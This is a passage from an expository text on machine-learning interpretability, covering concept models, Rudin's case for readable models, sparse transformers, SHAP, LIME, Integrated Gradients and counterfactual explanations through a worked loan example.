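Suppose the lender receives scanned documents instead of three yes-or-no facts. A network reads the scans and estimates "steady income" at 0.9, "low debt" at 0.1 and "guarantor" at 0.1, and the second part of the model uses these estimates to refuse the loan. A loan officer who finds a guarantor's signed letter among the documents can change the third number to 1 and rerun the second part, which now approves the loan. Koh and colleagues tested this kind of correction on knee X-rays, where the concepts were signs of arthritis such as bone spurs. When they replaced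 some of the network's estimates with radiologists' readings, the model graded the severity of the disease more accurately.

A poor choice of concepts reduces accuracy. According to the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), the bottleneck may discard information that the task needs but no listed concept captures. Experts usually define the concepts in advance, but MIT's *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* (2026) describes a different method, developed by Antonio De Santis and colleagues to reduce this loss. According to the article, it can turn any computer vision model into one that explains its predictions through understandable concepts. The researchers aim to improve accuracy and shorten explanations.

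### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin uses "black box" for models too complicated for anyone to follow and for models that a company keeps secret. The usual way to explain either kind is to build a second, simpler model that imitates its outputs. Rudin's main objection is that a simple model that always agreed with the black box could replace it, while one that sometimes disagrees is wrong in those cases, and the person reading an explanation can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

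A model that closely matches another model's outputs may still compute them differently. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race and concluded the program was biased against Black defendants. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't. COMPAS may not use race, and outsiders can't check by reading the program because the company keeps it secret.

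The dilemma applies most strongly to an explanation meant to stand in for the whole model. "With a guarantor, you would have been approved" is a claim about one applicant, and it can be exactly true even if no simple rule could replace the network. But the applicant has to ask again about every other change she is considering, whereas a published rule would let her work out the effect of each one herself.

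Rudin also has practical objections. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and if people mistype 1 percent of them, more than half of the forms will contain an error. It also leaves out the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to consider that separately, but Rudin suspects that many don't know it is missing. Such a gap would be easy to see in the four-line list that CORELS produced, which is about as accurate as COMPAS on the Florida data.

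She therefore suggests that no one should be allowed to deploy a black box for high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require organizations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She expects resistance, because a company can charge for each prediction of a secret model but not for a rule that anyone can copy.

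### Many models that are equally good

The proposal is weak if readable models are usually less accurate. Rudin says it is a myth that models must give up accuracy to be readable. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms her team tried differed in accuracy by at most 1 percent. Being able to interpret the results helped the team find and correct errors in the data, which improved the predictions much more than switching algorithms did. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's group entered a readable additive model instead and won a prize. She reports that readable models performed as well as black boxes on FICO's data.

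Rudin explains such results using what statisticians call the Rashomon set, which is the set of all models whose accuracy on a given dataset is within a small margin of the best. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Many different models often fit a finite dataset about equally well, so the set may be large and varied. The larger and more varied it is, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. Rudin suspects that large sets are common because very different algorithms often score about the same on the same data. This is a reason to search for an accurate readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists for a particular dataset or that an algorithm will find it.

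Rashomon sets also mean that a decision may not have a single reason. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, note that two models with nearly identical accuracy can yield contradictory explanations for the same input. They present this as an argument against post hoc methods, but it also applies to readable models. A lender might have two equally accurate rules, one that considers guarantors and one that considers years in the current job. Each would give the same refused applicant a different but faithful explanation. Rudin welcomes this variety because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them, but the applicant may want to know why the lender chose the rule it used to refuse her.

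### Two replies to Rudin

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tabular data, in which each column already means something, such as age or number of arrests. Rudin likewise claims only that accuracy differences are often insignificant for structured data with meaningful features. A critic can fairly object that these comparisons begin after someone has already turned the world into meaningful columns. Images, sound and text don't come in that form. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for understanding language models, says that interpretable-by-design models typically do worse than black boxes on large, complex tasks.

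For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. It might label a bird a clay-colored sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble those of known sparrows, using a weighted sum of these resemblances to choose the label. Such networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes they were adapted from. The comparisons are part of the computation, but the network has also learned what counts as a resemblance, so a viewer can see that it matched two heads without knowing whether the match was based on color or shape.

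The concept scores in a concept model can carry information that the concepts' names don't mention, which researchers call leakage. It arises because the part of the model that scores the concepts is trained to help the second part get the answer right. Suppose applicants from one district default more often. A lender's model could score "steady income" at 0.88 for them and 0.92 for everyone else, and the second part could learn to treat the two values differently. A loan officer would see a high score for steady income in both cases and wouldn't know that the applicant's district had affected the result.

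Madsen and colleagues describe leakage as a problem with a concept's label, not with the arithmetic. If a concept called "sports" also carries information about gender, the model will still correctly show how much the concept's number contributed to the output, but the reader will be wrong about what that number represents. Koh and colleagues could reduce leakage by training the two parts separately, giving the second part the true concept labels so that it never learned to use anything hidden in the estimates.

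### Language models with few connections

Attempts to make language models readable are more recent, and their drawbacks are easier to measure. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers at OpenAI on Python code. Transformers are the type of network behind current language models. After each training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections for a researcher to follow.

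The researchers then looked for circuits, the small groups of neurons and connections that carry out a single task. For each of 20 simple tasks, an algorithm removed as much of the network as it could while keeping performance at a set level. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later component uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end.

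Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far and treats a high average as a sign that one list is inside another. The researchers predicted from this that a long list would dilute the average and cause an error. When they tested it, the model did close long nested lists with too few brackets, and ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake. People could use the circuit to work out what input would fool the model, even though no one had prepared an answer to that question.

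Gao and colleagues needed about one researcher-day to read each circuit, and they had chosen three tasks that looked simple. Their models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the strongest systems. They suggest building readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and looking for the same circuits in larger models.

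The faithfulness of the circuits is also disputed. A post from the Anthropic Fellows Program, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduces the main results but presents evidence that the circuits differ from the model's true computations. This can happen because the algorithm searches for any small part of the network that can do the task, and the whole network may do it another way. Gao and colleagues found that disabling a circuit severely harmed performance, but they acknowledge that their test of faithfulness is imperfect. Anyone can inspect the nonzero weights, but choosing which of them explain an answer is still a post hoc step.

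A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), studies single weights instead of circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, restrict the activations instead of the weights. At each layer, the model's internal state must be a combination of a few features from a very large fixed set. The hardware computes each feature's direction from its index number when needed, which avoids storing the whole set. They trained models with about 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and estimate that training at the larger size takes 8 to 14 times as much compute as training an ordinary model of similar ability. The features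 come without names, so people still have to work out what each one represents.

### Guide Labs' concept model

The company Guide Labs has put named concepts into Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. To get the names, Madsen and colleagues had a language model tag millions of passages and grouped the tags into 33,732 concepts, most of them topics such as "state elections". A second model then labeled the training text with these concepts.

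Just before Steerling chooses a word, it rebuilds its internal state as a sum of three parts:

state = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The model learns the unnamed concepts on its own, and there are about three times as many of them as named ones. The final layer only multiplies and adds, so the score of each possible word is exactly the sum of a contribution from every concept and one from the remainder. On average, named and unnamed concepts together account for about 88 percent of the size of these contributions, so the figure doesn't show how much of the output a reader could trace to named concepts. Dropping the remainder would have raised the figure to 100 percent, but the developers kept it because the model was noticeably less capable without it.

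Steerling averages 51.6 percent on seven standard tests, while six older open models of similar size average between 48.2 and 67.3. The other models used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation in training, so the comparison can't isolate how much the concepts reduce performance. To measure that, the developers trained smaller models with and without concepts. They report a small reduction that doesn't grow with scale, although the trend is harder to interpret because the concept module made up most of the smallest models. After further training to follow instructions, Steerling averaged 33.6 percent on six tests, against 51.7 for OLMo 2 and 55.4 for LLaMA 3. Its named and unnamed concepts also overlapped more than before.

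*Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) presents the platform through which invited users have been able to try the model since June 2026. A user can click on a passage of the model's answer to see which concepts contributed to it and which training texts it most resembles. Guide Labs doesn't estimate whether those texts caused the output. Users can also strengthen or suppress a concept and compare the new answer with the old one. When Plant and Guo asked for a description of a computer scientist, the model described a man. After they suppressed the concept "Person-Role Nouns", the description was gender neutral. The concept's name doesn't mention gender, so a user would probably have to find this effect by experiment.

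### What a reader can work out alone

A short rule list or score sheet does well on both tests. Anyone can use it to answer questions its designers never considered, such as whether a person's job matters (it doesn't) or whether turning 40 lowers the score (it does, by one point). The answers are faithful because the reader is following the model itself, but only while the model is small enough to follow. Experiments are needed to find out whether people make better decisions with such a model. Unlike XPLAIN, the sheet contains no reasons for its points, so a reader can't learn from it why an arrest under a local ordinance should count, or whether counting it is fair.

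With a concept model, the reader can answer questions about the path from concepts to output. The loan officer can find out whether a guarantor would change the decision, even if nobody foresaw the question. If the applicant asks why the network classified her income as unsteady, the officer has to look inside the first part of the model, which is an ordinary neural network. If she asks whether her address mattered, the officer can't rule it out from the list of concepts, because one of them may encode information about her address.

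Steerling is also only partly readable, since most of its computation takes place before the concepts appear. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable. A user who asks why an answer about Africa mentions fish may learn that the concept "Marine Sea Life" contributed. But a list of concepts gives little help with whether the model worked out a sum or remembered it, since "arithmetic" could appear either way.

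## Scores for how much each input mattered

If a neural network makes the lender's decisions, the refused applicant has no score sheet to read, but the lender can still run the network and study how its output depends on its inputs. Feature attribution summarizes that dependence for a single output by scoring how much each input contributed. For an image, the scores form a saliency map, in which the pixels with the largest scores are brightest.

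LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients are three of the best-known methods for scoring how much each input contributed to a model's output. Each defines "contributed" differently, so they can give different scores for the same model and input.

### A straight line near one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). A complicated function may be nearly linear close to a given input, so LIME fits a small linear model to the complicated model's outputs near that input and presents the linear model's weights as the scores. LIME has to run the complicated model but doesn't need access to its internals.

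To explain why a classifier assigned a text to some category, LIME makes thousands of variants of the text by deleting words at random, and runs the classifier on each. It then looks for the linear model g that minimizes

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the classifier's output for the variant z, and g(z) is the linear model's prediction of that output. The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²) makes errors count more for variants close to the original text x, where D measures distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω(g) penalizes complexity. LIME makes it infinite for any g that uses more than a chosen number of words, so the explanation stays short.

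Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 percent accuracy. For one post, LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. Measuring accuracy had not exposed this problem. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group.

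Ribeiro and colleagues also describe where LIME fails. For images, LIME hides patches instead of words, so it can't explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro", because the color is in every patch. If the model's output changes in a sharply nonlinear way even near the original input, no straight line will fit it well, although a user can measure how bad the fit is.

The choice of σ also affects what the scores mean. Suppose LIME's variants are the eight kinds of loan applicant. If the fit counts only those who differ from the refused applicant in at most one fact, steady income gets a weight of 0, and low debt and a guarantor get 1 each. If it counts all eight kinds equally, steady income gets 3/4 and the other two get 1/4 each. The first fit describes what a single change would do for her, while the second describes the lender's applicants in general. Someone who sees only the three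 weights can't tell which fit produced them.

### Sharing out the difference from the average

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presented SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which uses a formula from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among players who had contributed unequally. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and the model's output as the winnings.

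The formula requires a value for every possible team, including incomplete ones. SHAP uses an average:

v(S) = E[f(z) | z agrees with x on the inputs in S]

This is the model's average output over all cases z that share the inputs in the set S with the case x being explained. If S is empty, v(S) is the average over everyone. If S contains every input, v(S) is the output for x itself. The score of input i, when there are M inputs, is then

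φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. The last bracket is how much the average changes when someone who already knows the inputs in S also learns input i. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The score is therefore the average change that input i makes, over every order in which someone could learn the inputs.

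The loan example is small enough to work out by hand. The lender approves three of the eight kinds of applicant, so if all eight are equally common, the average approval is 3/8. The refused applicant has steady income, high debt and no guarantor.

| What is known about her | Kinds of applicant that match | Kinds approved | v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |
| Steady income | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
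| High debt | 4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| No guarantor | 4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Steady income, high debt | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Steady income, no guarantor | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| High debt, no guarantor | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All three facts | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Three facts can come in six orders. For instance, in the order income, debt, guarantor, the average goes from 3/8 to 3/4, then 1/2, then 0, so the changes are +3/8, −1/4 and −1/2.

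| Order of learning | Income | Debt | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, guarantor | +3/8 | −1/4 | −1/2 |
| Income, guarantor, debt | +3/8 | −1/2 | −1/4 |
| Debt, income, guarantor | +1/4 | −1/8 | −1/2 |
| Debt, guarantor, income | 0 | −1/8 | −1/4 |
| Guarantor, income, debt | +1/4 | −1/2 | −1/8 |
| Guarantor, debt, income | 0 | −1/4 | −1/8 |
| Average (the SHAP score) | +5/24 | −7/24 | −7/24 |

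The scores add up to −9/24, or −3/8, which is exactly the difference between the average applicant's 3/8 and her 0.

Real models have too many inputs for software to calculate these scores exactly. With 20 inputs, each score requires comparisons for more than half a million sets. Lundberg and Lee showed that a linear fit like LIME's produces the same scores if it uses a particular set of different weights, so software can estimate the scores from a sample of sets. Most models also can't run with inputs missing, so the usual implementations fill the gaps with values from a background dataset. They ignore any correlation between inputs, which can produce combinations that no real person has.

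Lundberg and Lee justify Shapley's formula by arguing that only it gives scores that add up to the output, are zero for absent inputs, and never fall when a model changes so that an input contributes more. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) gives a counterexample to this claim. The argument also needs symmetry, meaning that inputs with equal contributions get equal scores. None of these properties concerns what would happen if the applicant changed something.

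### What the applicant can do with her scores

The scores provide a reasonable short answer to the applicant's question, "Why did you refuse me?" Her debt and her lack of a guarantor counted against her equally, and her income counted in her favor. The scores are less help if she asks why steady income was not enough, since they don't contain the rule that income is necessary but not sufficient.

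The scores are also a poor guide to what she should change. Two equal negative scores don't show whether she has to fix both problems or only one. A stricter lender that required steady income, low debt and a guarantor would refuse her with scores of +1/24, −1/12 and −1/12. The signs and the ranking are the same, but she would have to fix both problems to get that loan. The size of a score also doesn't measure what a change would achieve. With the first lender, a guarantor would raise her output from 0 to 1, not by 7/24.

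Suppose she asks whether a guarantor would help someone whose debt is low. Her own scores don't apply to that person, so the lender would have to compute new ones. For an applicant with steady income, low debt and no guarantor, they are +5/12, +7/24 and −1/12. The missing guarantor gets a negative score even though finding one would not change the decision. This is because in some orders the missing guarantor becomes known before the low debt, and at that point it lowers the average chance of approval.

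As for why it is right to require a guarantor, the scores contain nothing about defaults or fairness.

### Gradients and their integral

A faster way to score a neural network's inputs is to use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input changes slightly. A computer can calculate it for every pixel of an image in one pass. Many early saliency maps simply displayed it.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a simple case where the gradient misleads. A function of one input rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, which suggests that x doesn't matter, although x is the only thing that could have raised the output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a neutral baseline input x′, such as a black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from there to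 the real input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point where F is evaluated moves from the baseline to the real input. In the simple case, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the integral is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 between the baseline and the input gives a score of 1, which is the full change in the output. In practice, 20 to 300 points along the line are enough to approximate the integral.

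Integrated Gradients and SHAP share two properties that matter for what follows.

- Completeness means that the scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline, as the loan scores do.
- Linearity applies to additive models, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … Each input must then get the score it would have if its own function were the whole model.

Methods with these properties can still give different scores. For example, the function min(x₁, x₂) returns the smaller of two numbers. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives the whole change of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the line from the baseline to the input. Shapley's formula gives each input 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues called it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result, but argued that Integrated Gradients was the only method of its class to meet a list of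 requirements. Other researchers later found counterexamples to that claim. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) then supplied new lists that do single it out.

Sundararajan and colleagues also require that two networks get identical scores if they give the same output for every input, however differently they compute it. This is sensible if the scores are meant to describe the function, but it limits how faithfully they can describe the computation. A program that checks income first and one that looks applicants up in a table would get the same scores if their outputs always matched, so the scores can't show which process produced the refusal.

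### Two early checks

By 2018 there were many kinds of saliency map, and researchers often chose between them by eye. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether the maps depended on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer starting from the output, and compared the maps before and after. A map that explains what the network has learned should change when the learned weights are replaced.

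Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which uses the gradient at a late layer of the network. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients, produced almost the same map however much of the network was random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without any training. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible in its maps after much of the network had become random, but the pattern of positive and negative scores had changed completely. In another test, the researchers trained networks on images with shuffled labels, and some maps still looked plausible.

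The check can only expose a bad method, because a map that changes with the weights may still misrepresent them. The check remains in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for instance, applies it to a new image classifier.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a dishonest developer could exploit the artificial inputs these methods rely on. For three datasets about crime and credit, they built models that decided real cases purely by race or gender. The same models did not discriminate on the unrealistic inputs that LIME and SHAP generate, so the scores hid the bias, and an auditor who trusted them would have approved the models. *SHLIME* (2025) is an attempt to counter this attack.

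### A theorem about nearby behavior

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that complete and linear scores can mislead even about models that, unlike the one Slack and colleagues used, were not designed to deceive. The theorem concerns questions about what a model does when one input changes a little, such as whether a slightly higher income would help an applicant or whether an X-ray classifier responds to a watermark.

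Suppose a user has to decide from the scores whether a model has behavior A (say, its output rises with income) or behavior B (its output falls). Let specificity be the probability that the user correctly recognizes A, and sensitivity the probability that the user correctly recognizes B, each taken for the least favorable model of its kind. Someone who ignores the scores and answers "B" with probability t has a sensitivity of t and a specificity of 1 − t. The theorem is that for any complete and linear method, and any way of using its scores,

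specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so the user is guaranteed nothing better than guessing.

The proof makes two assumptions. First, the input can vary continuously around its current value, and some of the baseline lies outside that neighborhood. If the baseline is the training data, one example with a value outside the neighborhood is enough. Second, the class of possible models includes functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. The theorem does not cover the loan rule, whose inputs are three yes-or-no facts, although the rule's scores had similar problems.

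The idea of the proof is easiest to see with one input. Completeness makes the score equal to the model's output for this applicant minus its average output over the baseline. Suppose two models both give her 0.5, but if her income rose slightly, one model's output would go up and the other's would go down. We can make both averages equal 0.4 by adjusting the models' outputs for people with very different incomes. Both models then give her income a score of +0.1. The same method can produce a model with any chosen behavior near the applicant and any chosen score, and linearity extends it to many inputs.

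Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that made this mistake. It took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's outcome, but the theorem shows that a score of zero doesn't imply that.

Networks trained on real data may behave better than the theorem's worst case, so the researchers tested this on eight datasets. Five were tables (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location and the age of abalone) and three were collections of small images. For each dataset they trained ten networks and drew 20 test cases. They changed one input in small steps, reran the network each time, and checked whether the scores would have predicted which direction of change raised the output and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all.

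SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method beat guessing by much on images. The image test was severe because it concerned single pixels rather than whole regions, but the results for tabular data are harder to dismiss.

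If the model is linear, the scores do reveal how it responds to changes. For infinitesimally small changes, the plain gradient is reliable by definition. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are not reliable even for these changes, because their scores also depend on how the model behaves on baseline cases far from the input. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on changed inputs.

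### When the deciding input scores zero

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, April 2026) gives an example that, like that theorem, doesn't involve estimation. The model has three inputs. If input 1 equals 1, the prediction is 1, whatever the others are. If input 1 equals 0, the prediction is 0, 4 or 7, depending on inputs 2 and 3. In the case to be explained, input 1 equals 1, so changing the other two can't alter the prediction.

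The exact SHAP scores are 0 for input 1, 0.083 for input 2 and −0.5 for input 3. Input 1 scores 0 because its positive and negative effects cancel. Learning input 1 first lowers the expected prediction from 17/12, the average over all cases, to 1. But if input 3 is already known to equal 2, the expected prediction is 1/2, and learning input 1 raises it to 1. Weighted by Shapley's formula, the four possible changes from learning input 1 are −5/36, −4/36, +3/36 and +6/36, which sum to zero. Létoffé and colleagues report similar failures in models with continuous inputs and outputs.

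Their repair keeps Shapley's formula but replaces the average. The new v(S) is 1 if fixing the inputs in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. In the example, the scores become 1, 0 and 0.

The repair also improves the loan scores. For the refused applicant, high debt and no guarantor are together enough for refusal, so they get 1/2 each and her income gets 0. For the applicant with steady income and low debt, the missing guarantor now correctly gets 0. But the refused applicant still can't learn from the corrected scores how many problems she must fix, because her scores would be the same under the stricter lender, which requires steady income, low debt and a guarantor.

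Létoffé and colleagues compared their tool, nuSHAP, with SHAP on 11 datasets, scoring how far the two agreed on the most important inputs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). Average agreement ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small table of data on iris flowers. They conclude that the two tools' results are essentially uncorrelated, which fits the larger datasets better than the small ones. They want researchers to reassess the most significant published findings that relied on SHAP. SHAP's supporters point to its record in science and business and to the original paper's more than 34,000 citations, but Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity cannot replace rigor.

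### One model, one applicant, two explanations

SHAP software usually estimates the scores, and the estimates can vary between runs. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran it repeatedly on the same trained models and inputs. In one example, a model refuses a loan to an applicant, Alice, with high confidence. The top three factors were the amount of credit, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan in one run, and her savings, checking account and credit history in another.

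The amount of disagreement depended on the data. Each run used a fresh sample of 100 background cases. With one type of neural network and a large credit dataset, the top factor differed in 42.9 percent of comparisons between runs. On two smaller datasets, the top factor stayed in first place in about 96 or 97 percent of runs. The scores often differed only slightly, but a small shift can reorder scores that are close together, and people tend to pay attention to the order.

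A fixed summary of the background data made the runs agree much better, but their top three factors often differed from those SHAP gave when it used all the training data. Hwang and colleagues point out that these differences may not be errors, because a different background defines a different set of averages, so the software is computing something different. They recommend reporting how scores vary over several runs instead of presenting one run as the explanation.

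### The question the scores answer

The best defence of SHAP is that its scores correctly measure what Lundberg and Lee said they measure, which is how to get from the average output to this one. For the refused applicant, the scores of +5/24, −7/24 and −7/24 are exactly how much each of her three facts moved the expected approval on its way from 3/8 to 0, averaged over all orders of learning them. The scores of 0, 0.083 and −0.5 in the example with three inputs are correct in the same sense. It is a mistake to read either set of scores as showing which inputs fix the prediction.

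The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not refute this defence, because it concerns what scores imply about small changes. A positive score for income means that the applicant's income compares well with the baseline, not that earning more would help. But few people want to know about an average over the orders in which inputs could be learned. When the applicant asks why she was refused, she probably wants to know what set her apart from people who succeeded, or what she could do about it.

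Sometimes the lender can make the two questions the same by choosing a different background. If the background is just the applicant's approved neighbor, who differs from her only in having a guarantor, her SHAP scores are 0 for income, 0 for debt and −1 for the missing guarantor. This is a complete and correct answer to "Why did you refuse me and approve my neighbor?" But she has to know of such a neighbor to ask, and SHAP has no procedure for finding one.

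## Answers to "why not" and "what would have to change"

If a refused applicant doesn't know anyone similar who was approved, the lender's software can construct a similar applicant whom the model would approve. A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the input would have changed the output, and a program can find those changes by running the model on altered versions of the applicant's data. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving such explanations to people affected by automated decisions. In the paper's example, an applicant learns that she would have been offered a loan if her income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. The explanation is meant to help her understand the decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without having to understand the model.

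### Searching for the nearest different case

Let x be the applicant's data, f(x) the model's output and y′ the output she wants. The program looks for the altered data x′ that minimize

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term measures how far the new output is from the one she wants. The second measures how far the altered data are from her real data, so that the search doesn't return someone far richer than she is. The number λ sets the balance between them. If λ is small, the best x′ is almost identical to x and the output is still a refusal, so the program raises λ and searches again until the output is close enough to y′. The search can use the same optimization software that trains a network, except that it adjusts the data instead of the weights, which stay fixed.

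For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k, which is how far a typical person in the data is from the median. Dividing by it puts dollars and years on a common scale. Adding up absolute differences instead of squared ones tends to produce answers that change only a few inputs, which makes them easier to communicate.

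The choice of distance strongly affects which changes the search suggests. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race, coded as 0 for white and 1 for Black. They searched for changes that would have given each of five students an average prediction. With plain squared distances, the search returned race values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they restricted race to 0 or 1, it returned grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6. With the distance above, the grade averages stayed the same and the exam scores changed by believable amounts.

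According to their counterfactuals, the two Black students would have needed a higher exam score and to be white. They can't change their race, but the result shows that the network's predictions for them depended on it. The counterfactuals for the other three students left race unchanged, but race may still have affected their predictions, because a counterfactual reveals only some of the inputs on which an output depends.

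### Advice a person can use

Researchers use the word "recourse" for changes a person could make to get a better decision. The nearest change that would alter the decision may not be one the person can make. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) surveys methods that search for "minimal, plausible, and actionable explanations", with plausibility and actionability written into the search as constraints. For example, a program can hold race fixed and allow age only to increase. It still needs a sensible measure of effort. The median absolute deviation reflects how much people differ from one another, not how hard it is for one person to change. Incomes vary widely, so a formula that uses this measure may treat a large raise as a small change.

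The altered values also have to be realistic in combination. For example, Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating a change in income together with a change in career.

It helps to offer several alternatives. Under the loan rule, lowering the debt and adding a guarantor are equally small changes. If the program mentions only the guarantor, an applicant with no solvent relatives learns nothing useful, although she might have been able to pay off her debt. The program can find alternatives by repeating the search from different random starting points, since each search may end at a different answer.

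Another difficulty is that changing one input may change others. Suppose a lender approves people whose savings plus half their yearly income come to at least $30,000. An applicant with $6,000 in savings and an income of $40,000 has a total of $26,000. If the program changes only her income, it will report that she needs a raise of $8,000. But if she saves a quarter of any raise, a raise of about $5,300 will be enough after a year, because her savings will grow too. And if the lender also counts years in the current job, taking a better-paid job elsewhere may lower her chances.

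Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out such causal effects. They argue that accurate causal models are hard to build and explain, and that people can use counterfactuals to find errors in their data without a causal model. Their argument holds for someone whose income the lender recorded incorrectly, since she only needs to know what the lender's model would do with the right figure, but not for someone deciding whether to change jobs.

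Advice that was correct when given can also stop working when the model changes. Because the search keeps the change to the input small, x′ usually lies just on the approving side of the boundary. Suppose the lender tells the applicant in March that debt below $10,000 would have been enough. By December she has reduced it to $9,900, but the lender has retrained the model on newer loans, and the limit is now $9,000. The explanation was true of the model that refused her, but following it didn't get her the loan. Aiming for a larger margin would make the advice safer but harder to follow. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) cites research on counterfactuals that survive small changes to the input or to the model's parameters. The lender could also promise to honor its advice for a year, which would shift the risk from the applicant to the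 lender.

### Reasons that fix the output

A counterfactual describes one altered case, whereas a logical explanation makes a claim about every possible case. A sufficient reason, or abductive explanation, is a set of input values that fixes the output whatever the other inputs are. A set S is sufficient for the input x if

f(z) = f(x) for every z that agrees with x on S

S must also be minimal, meaning that removing any one value makes it insufficient. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of inputs for which changing their values can alter the output while the other inputs stay the same.

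The refused applicant's only sufficient reason is high debt together with no guarantor, because the lender refuses everyone with that combination, whatever their income. High debt isn't sufficient by itself, since the lender approves people with high debt who have a steady income and a guarantor. She has two contrastive explanations, her high debt and her lack of a guarantor, because changing either one is enough for approval.

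Income appears in neither kind of explanation, and Létoffé and colleagues call such an input irrelevant. SHAP nevertheless gave her income a positive score. The two results are compatible because steady income raises an applicant's average chance of approval but had no bearing on this refusal. She would still be wrong to conclude that she can give up her job, because if she finds a guarantor, the sufficient reason for her approval will be steady income together with the guarantor.

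The table adds two other cases. The stricter lender is the one that requires steady income, low debt and a guarantor.

| Case | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
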